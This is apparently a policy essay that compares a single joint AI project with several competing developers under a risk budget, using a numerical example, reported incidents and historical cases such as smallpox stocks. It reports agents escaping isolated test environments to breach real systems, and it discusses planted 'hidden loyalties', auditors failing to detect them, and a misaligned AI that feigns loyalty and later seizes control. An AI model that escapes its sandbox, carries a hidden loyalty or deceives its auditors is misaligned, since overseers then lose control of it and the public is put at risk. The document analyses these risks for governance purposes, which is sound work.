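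Anthropic's agents, for example, had been instructed to attack targets in a simulation and treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. Hamit (2026) reports in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* that a fictional target in an OpenAI test had the same name as a real website. Hamit adds that OpenAI's break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face was a separate incident, in which OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown vulnerability to leave an isolated environment.

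The Irregular incidents show that shared risk can come from outside the developers. Four companies with different staff, models and management had the same accident because they used the same supplier. An assessor who compared only the companies' training methods would have missed this connection. Developers may also share cloud providers, software libraries and chips.

A shared cause does not make the whole risk common, though. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a contractor's mistake lets every developer's agents escape, and that each developer's agents then have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. One developer would bring a risk of 0.2 percent. Five would bring 0.96 percent, almost as much as if their risks were entirely independent. Any two developers would fail together ten times as often as they would if their risks were independent, roughly the same excess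 as in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Yet having fewer developers would still bring almost its full benefit, because each extra group of agents that escapes is another chance of disaster. A flaw would count as common risk in the sense of the running example only if it nearly always led to catastrophe, or to the same result for every developer.

There are too few incidents to estimate how large the common share is. They involve one mistake at one contractor, and nobody knows how many similar accidents went unnoticed. None came close to a catastrophe. They also don't show that the agents wanted to escape. Hamit reports that Anthropic found no evidence of its models pursuing goals of their own. A joint project might well have hired the same contractor and had the same accident, but with agents from one developer instead of four.

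### Who would find the error

The same incidents are also useful evidence about outside checking, because a private evaluator and a public institute each identified some that involved somebody else's models. The evaluator, Irregular, told the affected companies in late July, and Meta says it learned of its breach that way. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*, the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine evaluation, in a case that OpenAI later disclosed.

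Rivals played a less direct part. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared nine days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and it encouraged other AI companies to do similar reviews. Anthropic had found its three cases by going through 141,006 test runs. One company's embarrassment helped its competitors by showing them what kind of accident to look for.

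A developer that finds a problem may not make it public. Google had known about its incidents since late July but confirmed them only in September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. According to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, Google said it had seen no need for a public statement because the affected companies suffered no damage. By the time Google confirmed the incidents, three competitors had disclosed similar cases, which made its silence easier to notice. A joint project would have no competitors whose openness could put pressure on it.

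A joint project could still hire contractors and admit public institutes, so outsiders could find errors in its work. The concern is that this outside checking would weaken over time. Forethought points out that a single project leaves fewer people with both the technical expertise to expose malpractice and a reason to do so. Institutes would find it harder to recruit people who had built frontier systems, because nearly all of them would work for the project or have worked there. Inspectors could also no longer compare safety results between companies.

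Independent evaluators can also create risk. The breaches came from a fault in an environment used to test for danger. If every developer relies on the same evaluator, that evaluator becomes a single point of failure even without a joint project. Using two evaluators with separate staff and equipment would help whether there is one joint project or many developers.

Inspectors increasingly use AI to check AI, so correlated errors are a problem for inspection too. Kim and colleagues had language models grade other models' answers. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. The effect was often stronger for models from the grader's own company. A joint project that used its own models to check each other would be especially exposed to this problem, while an outside developer could offer a different grader.

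Exam results suggest how many of one model's errors other models might catch. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5 percent of the questions correctly, and at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. At least one other model therefore correctly answered about five in six of the questions the best model missed. But a majority vote among the 15 scored only 84.3 percent, because models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong option. Some of the correct minority answers were probably also lucky guesses, given how many models answered. Outside developers are useful checkers if someone investigates when one of them disagrees, but a majority vote among them could override a correct warning.

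### Rival teams inside a joint project

A single organisation can compare separately developed versions of its own work. Knight and Leveson describe how the Airbus A310 used two separately developed programs to control its slats and flaps. If their results differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and the crew followed backup procedures. Swedish railways similarly turned signals red if two programs disagreed, and neither system had to identify which program was right.

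A joint project could likewise keep two or more teams that build safety tests separately and try to break each other's models. The 1986 experiment suggests that such teams might find nearly as many flaws as separate organisations would, since splitting the programmers between two universities did not stop them from making the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson concluded that relying on chance for diversity may not be enough. They recommended learning from hardware engineers, who look for ways several parts could fail together and then change the design.

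For AI, using different models seems to matter most. Nogueira and colleagues had groups of five programs vote. Groups that mixed models achieved 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, while groups from a single model achieved 24 percent. Changing the prompt made little difference. So if the project's teams all started from the same base model, their checks might catch much less than checks by outside developers with their own models. Training a second frontier model just for checking would bring back some of the repeated risk that a joint project is meant to avoid. An older or smaller model with different training data would be safer, but might miss the most sophisticated problems.

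Internal teams also answer to the same leadership, so a critic who exposes a dangerous flaw may lose a promotion, whereas a rival company would gain from exposing it. The project could reduce this problem by letting the checking teams stop a release and report directly to the assessors who enforce the risk budget. Even then, the sponsors could change the rules if the checks became inconvenient.

### Theft and sabotage

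A model's weights are the numbers that store what it has learned and determine how it behaves. Anyone who steals them and has enough computing power can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The thief then adds to the total risk as another developer would, but has no allotted share of the risk budget and follows no limit.

Forethought gives reasons to expect a merged Western project to be better protected than separate companies. It would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to guard. It could also spend more on security than any one company, and would probably have access to the highest level of government protection. Much of this also applies to a worldwide joint project, although states that distrust one another may not want to share their best security methods.

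The same project would also be a more valuable target. Forethought thinks it might attract more serious attacks, and earlier, before its defences were ready. An early theft would do less harm if the models were still weak, but only if the project had strong security by the time they became dangerous.

The size of a joint project also affects its security. Some weaknesses grow with the number of organisations, because each has its own security system, and others grow with the number of employees and buildings. If a government replaced three laboratories of 100 people each with a project of 1,000, a spy might have more people to bribe than before. If it merged only the 300 existing staff, the project would probably have fewer weak points than the three laboratories, because its security team would need to check one set of software instead of three.

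One joint project may be less vulnerable to theft than five companies with similar models. Leading models are close in capability, so a thief needs to break into only the least secure company. Suppose each of five companies has an independent 3 percent chance of having its model weights stolen over some period. The chance that at least one does is 14 percent. A joint project would be safer against theft as long as its own chance stayed below 14 percent, which is more than four times the chance for any one company.

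This advantage shrinks if governments can protect all the companies well. Forethought thinks the US government could provide or require strong security for several projects, and that technical breakthroughs might make such security cheaper. It also thinks merging is more likely to keep weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has great resources and would have a stronger motive to steal from a merged project. Overall, Forethought is unsure whether merging would make theft more or less likely.

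Sabotage differs from theft because the attacker wants to damage the work instead of copying it. If saboteurs destroyed the data centres of one company out of five, the other four could continue, whereas destroying the joint project's would stop frontier development. That would be a serious delay, but not a catastrophe of the kind the budget counts, and the unused risk allowance would still be available. A hidden change to the model would be far more dangerous. In a joint project, a saboteur could plant a flaw in the only frontier system, and there would be no rival model whose different behaviour might reveal it. The project's controllers could also plant such a flaw for their own purposes. Having a single target is therefore least worrying for theft and most worrying for hidden sabotage, where the danger depends largely on outside checking.

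### The running example with weaker outside checking

If weaker outside checking raises the joint project's risk per generation by half (e = 1.5), from 0.20 points to 0.30, the project completes 3.33 generations instead of 5. The five developers' total benefit remains 2.5, including the extra value of parallel attempts and the loss from racing.

A value of 1.5 for e means that outsiders would have prevented a third of the risk that the project fails to prevent itself. The joint project would lose its advantage over five developers if e exceeded 2, meaning that outsiders could have prevented more than half of that risk. If internal rival teams and public institutes made up for part of the loss and brought e down to 1.25, the project would complete four generations. These figures leave out security because it could raise or lower the risk overall.

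The comparison also depends on how much of the developers' risk is shared, which the studies of correlated errors do not establish. The table uses the earlier assumptions about racing (k = 1.5) and parallel attempts (m = 1.24 for two developers and 1.5 for five).

| Common share of the risk | Joint project (e = 1.5) | Two developers | Five developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1 |
| Half | 3.3 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
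| Three quarters | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Nine tenths | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| All | 3.3 | 4.1 | 5 |

When three quarters of their risk is common, two developers now do as well as the joint project. Five do better than it only if more than 87.5 percent of their risk is common. The bottom rows probably overstate how well the developers do, since such similar companies would gain less from parallel attempts. If five such companies produced nothing of value beyond what one would (m = 1), their figure in the last row would fall from 5 to 3.3, the same as the joint project's.

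## Concentration of power as a risk the budget must cover

Every risk in the running example so far comes from AI that escapes human control or from people who use it to kill. A risk budget could include only these risks, or it could also count the chance that somebody uses AI to seize power illegitimately.

The choice matters because a seizure of power is the main danger that a joint project adds. In the latest version of the example, the joint project completes 3.33 generations, while the five developers obtain a benefit of 2.5. If the budget covers only accidents and misuse, the joint project does better by a third. But if having a single project also adds 0.25 percentage points to the chance of a seizure of power, the total risk would be about 1.25 percent, of which the budget would count only 1 percent.

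There are two practical reasons to leave concentration of power out of the budget. People who test models for dangerous capabilities are not especially skilled at judging the political ambitions of whoever runs the project, and sponsoring governments would resent the attempt. The world could instead set a separate limit on the risk of a seizure of power. But someone would still have to estimate that risk, and a joint project that exceeded the limit could not go ahead, however safe its models were.

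Assessors would also have to decide what counts as a seizure of power. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a hypothetical council of officials and company executives that controls all American AI development. One company holds three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. By 2035, the executives' AI systems draft most proposals, assess the options and filter the information that reaches the other members. The executives could take over openly but don't need to. A budget that counted only coups would exclude this scenario, so the definition would have to include control through hidden manipulation.

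### How one project concentrates power

A coup today needs many willing people. Soldiers can refuse orders, officials can resign and workers can strike. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check, because a leader could replace all these people with systems that obey one person. The paper calculates that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion AI workers, if AI used computing power as efficiently as the human brain does. The range is wide because estimates of how much computation a brain performs differ by a factor of 10,000.

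The argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. The risk of concentrated power might therefore be small for the first generations built under a risk budget and much larger for later ones.

The danger exists with several developers too, but a joint project would have no rivals with similar systems. An army that bought AI from three independent developers could have the systems monitor one another, and a hidden loyalty in one developer's systems would not give anybody control of the rest. With a joint project, the army and the civil service would depend on one supplier for all their AI.

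Fewer people would also have access to the best AI, because a joint project would have no competitors pushing it to release its best systems. Politicians, judges and journalists would then have only weaker AI to help them notice and resist an attempt to take power.

Even a few months' delay could matter a lot once AI does all the work of AI research. Davidson forecasts a 40 percent chance that better software alone would bring as much progress in the first four months after that point as three years did at recent rates. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he added that politicians may have good AI advisers and still ignore their warnings, so access is only part of the problem.

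A lone project would probably also work more closely with the government. Forethought points out that a government has limited attention and only one president, so it can form closer ties with each project when there are fewer of them. Those ties would give the project resources unrelated to AI, and neither side would be well placed to restrain the other.

Hidden loyalties might be the hardest problem to detect. A secretly loyal system appears to serve its users while advancing someone else's interests. The head of a project could tell its AI researchers to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models. That generation would pass it on to its successors, and copies would eventually run in the army and the civil service. Researchers have already trained models to hide their intentions, but according to Davidson and colleagues this deception is still basic and easy to discover.

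To find a more sophisticated loyalty, auditors would need AI about as capable as the AI they were checking. If only one project has such AI, the auditors must borrow it from that project, and it may share the loyalty they are looking for. An accidental flaw is easier to deal with, since the project's leaders would normally want auditors to find it.

A plot of this kind could still fail. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson expected armies to use hundreds of specialised AI systems instead of copies of one model. A plotter who wanted to control them all would have to build the loyalty into each one and get it past the army's reviewers. Davidson did not know whether that would be possible.

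Power may also change the people who hold it. Most people behave decently partly because they depend on others, who can criticise them, refuse to help or leave. The leaders of a dominant project would depend on others less, so they would feel less of this pressure. A project that everybody expected to become dominant would also attract people who wanted to control it.

Most of this research concerns a single American or Western project. In a worldwide joint project, no single government would have as much control over the developers, although the country hosting the data centres might have nearly as much. But a worldwide project would have no competitor, unlike a Western project, which would still face a Chinese rival.

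### Forethought's verdict

Forethought's note on a single Western AI project, by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, concludes that it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad. Their best guess, which they call very uncertain, is that it would probably be bad on balance because it would concentrate power.

The guess depends on how much a merger would reduce other dangers. Hadshar and Davidson expect it to do little to prevent an AI takeover, since they doubt that it would reduce racing much overall. They also put the probability of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. If a merger cut that probability by a fifth, someone who starts at 50 percent would see it fall by 10 percentage points, which could easily outweigh the added risk of a dictatorship. The reduction would be only 1 point for someone who starts at 5 percent.

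A fixed risk budget changes this trade-off, because a joint project would spend any such gain in safety on further generations. Rival developers then become the better choice only if power concentration uses up more of the budget than the joint project saves.

Hadshar and Davidson list several ways they could be wrong. Securing several projects against theft might prove impossible, or regulation might fail to restrain racing. Someone might also design a single project with strong protection against coups, though Hadshar and Davidson have seen no convincing plan for one and ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own checks. They think good and bad versions of either structure differ more than the two structures do. A good version of either would depend on a competent US government, and a government that could run a joint project well could probably also regulate several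 companies well.

Much of the published argument comes from the same few people, so agreement among these sources is not independent confirmation. Hadshar and Davidson wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* with Lukas Finnveden, Hadshar wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, and Davidson gave both interviews.

### Concentrated power without a joint project

Supporters of a joint project can reply that a few private companies already hold a great deal of power over AI. Davidson agrees. He told AXRP that chief executives face few effective checks, and that nothing specific would stop a president from demanding AI without safeguards for use across the government and the army. The president would also have a strong bargaining position, with only a few companies to deal with.

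For that reason, Davidson thinks a central project carefully designed to prevent coups could be safer than the situation in 2025, but he expects that several regulated projects would be safer still. The second comparison is the relevant one for a risk budget, since both structures would have binding limits and outside assessors. But a limit on accidents and misuse does not stop chief executives from building AI that is loyal to them, so regulators of several companies would also need rules against that.

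The number of developers might also shrink without a merger. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the cost of frontier models grows 2.5 times each year, and they expect this to drive some developers out. They also think that the first developer to automate AI research might leave the others far behind. It could then protect its lead by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging their work. The result would be a single project that nobody had planned, without the safeguards that a planned one might have had.

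Some trends work against concentration. The computing power needed to match a given level of performance was falling by a factor of three each year, which helps trailing developers catch up. In Epoch AI's records, the models with the highest training costs came from four groups between 2000 and 2020 and from more than twenty afterwards. Davidson and colleagues consider these trends weaker than the pressures towards concentration.

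Forethought argues that rising costs favour fewer projects but not necessarily a single one. If AI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two projects could split the revenue and both survive. Laws against monopolies also make a single winner less likely.

A binding risk limit would also hinder a developer that raced ahead, because that developer would soon use up its share. This works only if assessors can see the models a company builds for its own use, since a runaway advance would probably start with those.

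### Whether states could check one another

In the most extreme form of concentration, one project ends up governing the world. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers how this might happen if AI improved itself very quickly. The first project to build AGI could automate the economy, build an army of machines and prevent others from developing comparable AI. The note calls these details speculative and says they depend on how fast, for how long and how independently of outsiders the AI could improve.

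The note argues that anybody who takes this possibility seriously has reason to prefer a project run by several democratic governments to one run by a company or a single state. A company's chief executive or largest shareholders would control its AI, and nobody has tested corporate boards as a check on political power. If one government in a coalition became more authoritarian, the others could oppose it. A market offers no such protection once one company is far enough ahead, because its competitors have no vote on what it does.

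But a coalition would have fewer outsiders to restrain it. Other countries could threaten a single state's project with war, or cut off the supplies it needs to make chips. A coalition with greater military power and the whole chip supply chain inside it would have less to fear from either. A worldwide joint project would have no outside states to restrain it, so its safety would depend entirely on its members' willingness to oppose one another.

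The note favours a coalition of democracies over a project in which every country has a say. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join a coalition. The note also argues that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from avoiding rule by one person. Going from one ruler to 100 million multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while going from there to all 8 billion multiplies it by only 80.

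That calculation may not persuade people outside the coalition. Leaving out China would also bring back the race that a joint project is supposed to end. The note says it covers only the implications of a possible world government, and that other considerations could outweigh its conclusions.

### The 2026 dispute over public ownership

In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the US government take a 50 percent stake in the large AI companies, and news reports described early talks between Trump administration officials and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about public shareholdings.

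The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) wants the government to go much further. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he argues that it should seize the companies without paying their owners. It could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. He considers this a question of sovereignty. He notes that a senior Anthropic researcher gave AI more than a 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade, and he does not trust a handful of rich owners to control such a technology. He also objects to a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, under which regulators would block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to cause $1 billion in damage.

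Adam Thierer opposes both nationalisation and softer forms of government control such as public shareholdings. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that officials would end up choosing which companies and technical ideas to support, whereas in a market many firms try different things and find out what works. He also cites government control of earlier communications technologies as evidence of the danger to free speech and innovation. He would rather deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and general regulation.

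Ackerman fears that owners will hold too much power, while Thierer has the same fear about officials. Neither argument shows how many projects there should be, and Thierer's case for competition is an argument against a private monopoly as much as a public one.

The risk of a seizure of power depends more on how many people would have to cooperate than on who owns the shares. If the president confiscated every leading AI company, the owners would lose their power, but one official might gain control of all frontier AI. If the government instead took minority stakes and left the companies under separate management, power would stay more divided. The 80,000 Hours profile warns more generally that stronger government oversight can make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

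### Plural values and lasting mistakes

A single project could do lasting damage even without a coup. Somebody has to decide what its AI does when laws, instructions and moral principles conflict. If everybody uses AI from the same project, one group's decisions apply everywhere.

Before the current debate, *Is Decentralized AI Safer?* (Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan, 2022) warned that central development could produce AI with a narrow set of moral views. It proposed spreading decisions among many voters using blockchains, which are shared digital records that no single party can alter. But it acknowledged that voters might need to know about a dangerous discovery to decide what to do with it, and that any of them could leak it.

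The 80,000 Hours profile gives the hypothetical example of the Romans' or the Victorians' moral blind spots becoming permanent policy. In the past, even a secure ruler eventually died, but AI systems could go on enforcing a ruler's values indefinitely. Strikes and uprisings would achieve little if machines did the work and the fighting. If one regime controlled the whole world, no foreign power could bring it down either.

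Some critics object even to a benevolent project. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, and on that definition people who live at the mercy of a power they cannot resist are unfree however well it treats them. Those who care mainly about welfare will give this objection less weight. They may also hope that thoughtful rulers would reflect on moral questions more than a divided world would, though the profile argues that a small group would draw on a narrow range of experience.

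Having many developers protects a diversity of values only if the developers differ from one another. Five companies with similar staff and the same customers could easily give their models similar outlooks, and a joint project run by dozens of states might represent more of humanity. Competition does at least let people who dislike one company's choices switch to another.

A loss of plural values can happen without a catastrophe, so in the running example it lowers the benefit of each generation and leaves the risk unchanged. If narrower values made each of the joint project's generations worth a tenth less, its total would fall from 3.33 to 3. If each were worth a quarter less, the project would only match the five developers.

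### The break-even in the running example

After setting aside t, the extra power-concentration risk of having only one project, the joint project can use 0.30 points of the remaining budget on each generation. It does exactly as well as the five developers when:

(1 − t) / 0.30 = 2.5

This gives t = 0.25, so the joint project keeps its advantage only if its extra power-concentration risk is below 0.25 percentage points. The project completes 3 generations if t is 0.1 and about 1.7 if t is 0.5.

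The break-even point depends on how well outsiders can check the joint project and on how many rivals it would replace. The table uses the same assumptions as before about racing, parallel attempts and common risk.

| Risk added by weaker outside checking | Break-even t against two developers | Break-even t against five developers |
|---|---|---|
| None (e = 1) | 0.34 points | 0.50 points |
| A quarter more (e = 1.25) | 0.17 points | 0.38 points |
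| Half as much again (e = 1.5) | 0.01 points | 0.25 points |

In the bottom row, almost any extra risk would make two developers the better choice. But two developers also concentrate power more than five do, so the true value of t is probably smaller in that comparison.

These figures assume that the rival developers carry no power-concentration risk of their own. If they carry a risk q, both structures must set q aside, and the extra risk at which a joint project breaks even with five developers falls to 0.25 × (1 − q). Suppose a joint project carries 0.4 points of this risk, and there is an even chance that one of the five developers pulls far ahead and becomes just as dangerous. The five developers then carry 0.2 points, and the two structures tie with a benefit of 2 each.

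The formula also adds all of the power-concentration risk, t, at the start, although that risk would probably grow as AI became more capable. If the joint project added some of this risk with every generation, the break-even would be 0.10 points per generation. A project that completed only the early, less capable generations might stay well below that.

### Whether anybody can estimate t

Existing estimates are far too rough to show whether t is above or below 0.25 points. When 80,000 Hours asked Davidson for the chance that a tiny group would seize control of the United States, he declined to give a figure but said he was not confident that it was below 1 percent. In the AXRP interview, he gave 10 percent and called the number very made up.

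Davidson reached his estimate by imagining two uncertain steps. Somebody powerful would have to decide to do something as extreme as building a secret loyalty into an AI, and the plan would then have to work. He suggested about 40 percent for each step, which gives 16 percent for both. At 30 percent each the result would be 9 percent, and at 50 percent each it would be 25 percent. Changing both guesses by ten points therefore shifts the result by about thirty times the margin that decides the running example. He then wondered whether his estimate should be higher, since either a company or the government might make the attempt.

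His 10 percent is also ten times the whole budget in the example. If people believed that estimate, they would first have to reduce the danger or accept a larger budget, whichever structure they chose. The estimate covers the total danger in one country, whereas t is the difference that a single project makes. Against five developers, the break-even is always a quarter of the budget, which is 2.5 percentage points for a 10 percent budget, and nobody can estimate the difference that precisely either.

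The risks may also overlap. Davidson describes a misaligned AI that pretends to be loyal to an ambitious person, helps that person take power and later takes over itself. Counting this as both a seizure of power and a loss of control would overstate the total risk. Fear of misalignment might also prevent some coups, because a plotter who doubted the AI's loyalty would hesitate to rely on it.

Comparing two dangers may be easier than estimating either alone. Davidson told AXRP that he considered an AI-enabled coup in the United States about as likely as an AI takeover. Suppose that a joint project's risk is split evenly, with 0.5 points for a seizure of power and 0.5 for everything else. The project then completes about 1.7 generations. Five developers do better if their risk of a seizure is below 0.33 points, so competition would have to remove more than a third of that risk. People can debate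 whether rivals, auditors and independent suppliers would prevent one plot in three, even if nobody knows how likely a plot is.

### How heavily to count a dictatorship

So far, a seizure of power has counted the same as any other catastrophe. Most people would survive a dictatorship, which is a reason to count it as less bad than human extinction. The 80,000 Hours profile lists other reasons for hope but describes them as not very convincing. AI might make everybody rich, rulers who could never lose power would have less reason to repress people, and some might sincerely want to improve the world.

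However, the budget also covers attacks that kill thousands of people, and a permanent dictatorship over billions would be far worse. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for only four years, from 1975 to 1979, and killed about a quarter of its people. A regime that could never fall would have victims in every later generation.

The harm from a coup also depends on the country. Davidson told AXRP that people who care mainly about the very long term might give little weight to a coup in a weak state, since that state would not control much of the future. The coup would still be terrible for everyone who lived there. He thinks a dictator in a leading AI power could do much wider harm, for example by forcing companies to charge other countries extortionate prices for AI.

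The break-even for t rises from 0.25 to 0.5 points if a seizure of power counts half as much as the other catastrophes, and falls to 0.125 if it counts twice as much. Assessors could also weigh temporary and permanent regimes separately. Suppose the joint project adds 0.1 points of risk of a permanent dictatorship and 0.3 points of risk of a temporary one, which counts a fifth as much. The weighted total is 0.16 points, and the joint project completes 2.8 generations. If all 0.4 points were the risk of a permanent dictatorship, it would complete only 2.

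## Lessons from smallpox stocks, weapons laboratories and the human genome

The running example uses invented values for duplicated work, racing and outside checking. No historical case provides the real values, because nobody has run frontier AI under a risk budget. But governments have previously had to decide whether one organisation or several should do dangerous or expensive work. Health officials cut the number of laboratories known to hold smallpox virus to two. The United States added a second laboratory to design nuclear weapons. A private company set out to sequence the human genome while a public project to do so was already under way.

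### Smallpox: from 75 laboratories to two

In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, fell ill with smallpox and later died. She worked above a laboratory that studied the virus. *Smallpox stocks do not belong to the United States or Russia* (Hammond, 2011) recounts that her mother also caught it but survived. Theirs were the last known cases anywhere, ten months after the last natural case, in Somalia.

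Most of the laboratories that held smallpox virus had given it up before Parker's death. According to *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, a chapter in the World Health Organization's (WHO) history of eradication, 75 laboratories held the virus in 1975. WHO asked those that didn't need it to destroy it or hand it over, and by July 1977 only 18 still had it. The Birmingham outbreak sped up the remaining reductions. Thirteen laboratories held the virus at the end of 1978, seven a year later, and two by the end of 1983.

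The laboratories lost little by agreeing to give up their smallpox stocks. Many had kept the virus only as a reference sample for diagnosing a disease that was disappearing. AI companies would be giving up their main business, so the speed of the smallpox reduction is weak evidence of how easily they would merge.

The two remaining sites were in Atlanta and Moscow, and Russia moved its stocks to a Siberian laboratory called VECTOR in 1994. An international commission had recommended in 1979 that no more than four centres keep the virus. Hammond traces the choice of Atlanta and Moscow to a technical meeting in 1977, and adds that accidents in Western Europe seem to have counted against keeping sites there. Both centres had led the research behind the eradication campaign. But Sandakhchiev also recalls in *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks* that the United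 States and the Soviet Union suspected each other of wanting to use such research for weapons. Probably neither would have trusted the other to hold the only stocks. If so, they needed a second site to reach an agreement, whatever it added to science.

### What each extra site would have added

The accident record allows a rough estimate of the risk per site. Laboratory infections caused two known outbreaks between 1973 and 1978. One was in Birmingham. The other was in London in 1973, when an infected laboratory worker survived but two hospital visitors caught the disease and died. If about 75 laboratories held the virus each year until 1976 and about 18 in each of the next two years, there were two outbreaks in roughly 340 laboratory-years. That is about 0.6 percent per laboratory per year. At this rate, and with independent accidents, the chance of at least one outbreak in ten years would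 be:

| Laboratories | Chance of an outbreak in ten years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 11% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 4 | 21% |
| 18 | 66% |
| 75 | 99% |

A third repository would have added about 5 percentage points per decade. The estimate is fragile, since it rests on two events in one country and on a guess about the number of laboratories before 1975. It also assumes that every laboratory carried the same risk. A laboratory that left a vial in a freezer for years created much less risk than one that grew the virus every week, so closing the idle laboratories probably removed less risk than the table implies.

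Concentrating the stocks also made it practical to protect each site better. In 1969 the WHO suggested little more than a separate room with a vestibule. Ten years later the Atlanta laboratory had a shower at the exit, filtered air and sealed cabinets that staff reached into through gloves. Atlanta and Moscow each spent more than three years building and testing new laboratories, and stopped research on the live virus in the meantime. Dozens of laboratories could hardly have done the same. A joint AI project might similarly lower the risk r of each generation, an advantage the running example leaves out.

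The absence of any known infection since 1983 is only weak evidence that the new precautions work. Even at the old accident rate, two laboratories operating for 43 years (86 laboratory-years) would have a 60 percent chance of no outbreak. The sites' engineering is better evidence that they are safer.

An escape could now do more harm, however. Asher (2026), in *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*, points out that a new outbreak could be devastating because people are no longer vaccinated against smallpox. The WHO's historians were more optimistic in the 1980s, when they expected health services to contain an accidental case, as happened in Birmingham. The chance of an accident and the damage it would do can move in opposite directions.

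### Forgotten samples and verification

The count of two sites includes only declared stocks. The WHO's investigators wrote to 823 laboratories and searched medical journals for papers on the virus, but several virologists who had declared in good faith that they held none later found some. Forgotten stocks turned up in California and Tanzania in 1979.

The best-documented discovery came 35 years later, in July 2014, when a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scientist was preparing to move out of a building on the National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland. In a shared cold room he found 12 cardboard boxes containing 327 vials, six of them labelled as smallpox virus. The labels suggested that the vials dated from between 1946 and 1964. FDA (2016) found that the agency had not made a full inventory of its laboratories when smallpox was eradicated, or in 2003, when a federal programme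 to control dangerous agents took effect. The scientist had used the room since 1992. Bernard's *Report of the Blue Ribbon Panel* concludes that nobody could establish who had owned the vials. The panel found no sign of malice, and nobody was harmed.

Inspections of the official sites cannot find such samples. WHO (2026) found nothing that required immediate correction on its latest visit to Atlanta, in April and May 2026, but that is evidence only of care at a known site. Visits have also been less regular than the two-year schedule implies. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists none at VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023.

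A hidden frontier AI programme should be easier to find than a smallpox vial at the back of a cold room, because training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of computing power and electricity. A stolen copy of a finished model is more like the vial, because it fits on a storage device and the owner's inventory still looks complete after the theft. Assessors of a risk budget would therefore need to look for undeclared developers as well as audit the declared ones, and keep part of the budget in reserve for those they miss.

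Limiting the number of sites also works only while the dangerous thing is hard to make from scratch. *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major* argues that modern genetics may have made the fate of the official stocks irrelevant, because scientists could recreate the virus with little technical difficulty. The falling cost of matching a given AI capability has a similar effect. A joint project might control the frontier for ten years and still be unable to control what others can build by the end of that period.

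### An arrangement that outlived its purpose

The two repositories were supposed to be temporary. In 1986 a WHO committee recommended destroying all the virus in October 1987. Governments later postponed a proposed destruction date from June 1996 to June 1999, and the repositories still hold the virus in 2026.

There were serious arguments for delay. The Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999) reports that American government advisers favoured destruction in principle but wanted drugs and vaccines tested first, in case somebody used an undeclared stock as a weapon. In 1999, five of the nine members of the WHO's own committee voted for immediate destruction, two for destruction after a review in five years, and two for keeping the virus indefinitely.

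Hammond, who wants the virus destroyed, stresses that the stocks belong to neither host country. The WHO's member states authorised the repositories and can withdraw that authorisation at any time. Yet by 2011 the two hosts, the United States and Russia, had refused for more than a decade to join a consensus on a date for destroying the stocks. Having the virus on their territory gave them more influence than the other members had. The host of a joint AI project's data centres could gain similar influence, so t should not be set at zero just because a project has many sponsors.

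The comparison with AI is weakest on benefits. Smallpox research had a narrow purpose, and a dozen more laboratories would have added little. Stored virus also stays the same from year to year, whereas AI developers keep making their systems more capable. The smallpox case therefore supports limiting the number of places that take the same risk, but it cannot show how much progress the world would lose by doing so.

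### A second weapons laboratory at Livermore

The United States designed its first nuclear weapons at Los Alamos in New Mexico. In September 1952 it opened a second laboratory at Livermore in California to compete with the first. The Atomic Energy Commission, a government agency, paid for both, and the University of California managed both.

Edward Teller, a physicist who had left Los Alamos the year before, was the main advocate of a second laboratory. He thought Los Alamos was developing the hydrogen bomb too slowly and that competition would produce new ideas. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the university's Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, offered a site and young staff. The Air Force added pressure by considering its own laboratory. But the commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, repeatedly recommended against the plan. They feared that a second laboratory would draw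 scarce scientists away from Los Alamos and delay work on the hydrogen bomb.

Early events favoured the sceptics. Los Alamos exploded the first full-scale hydrogen device on 1 November 1952, two months after Livermore opened. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, each yielded the equivalent of about 200 tons of TNT, far less than its designers wanted. Its first test of a hydrogen device, in 1954, yielded about a tenth of what they had predicted. If the commission had judged the experiment after two years, it might well have closed Livermore.

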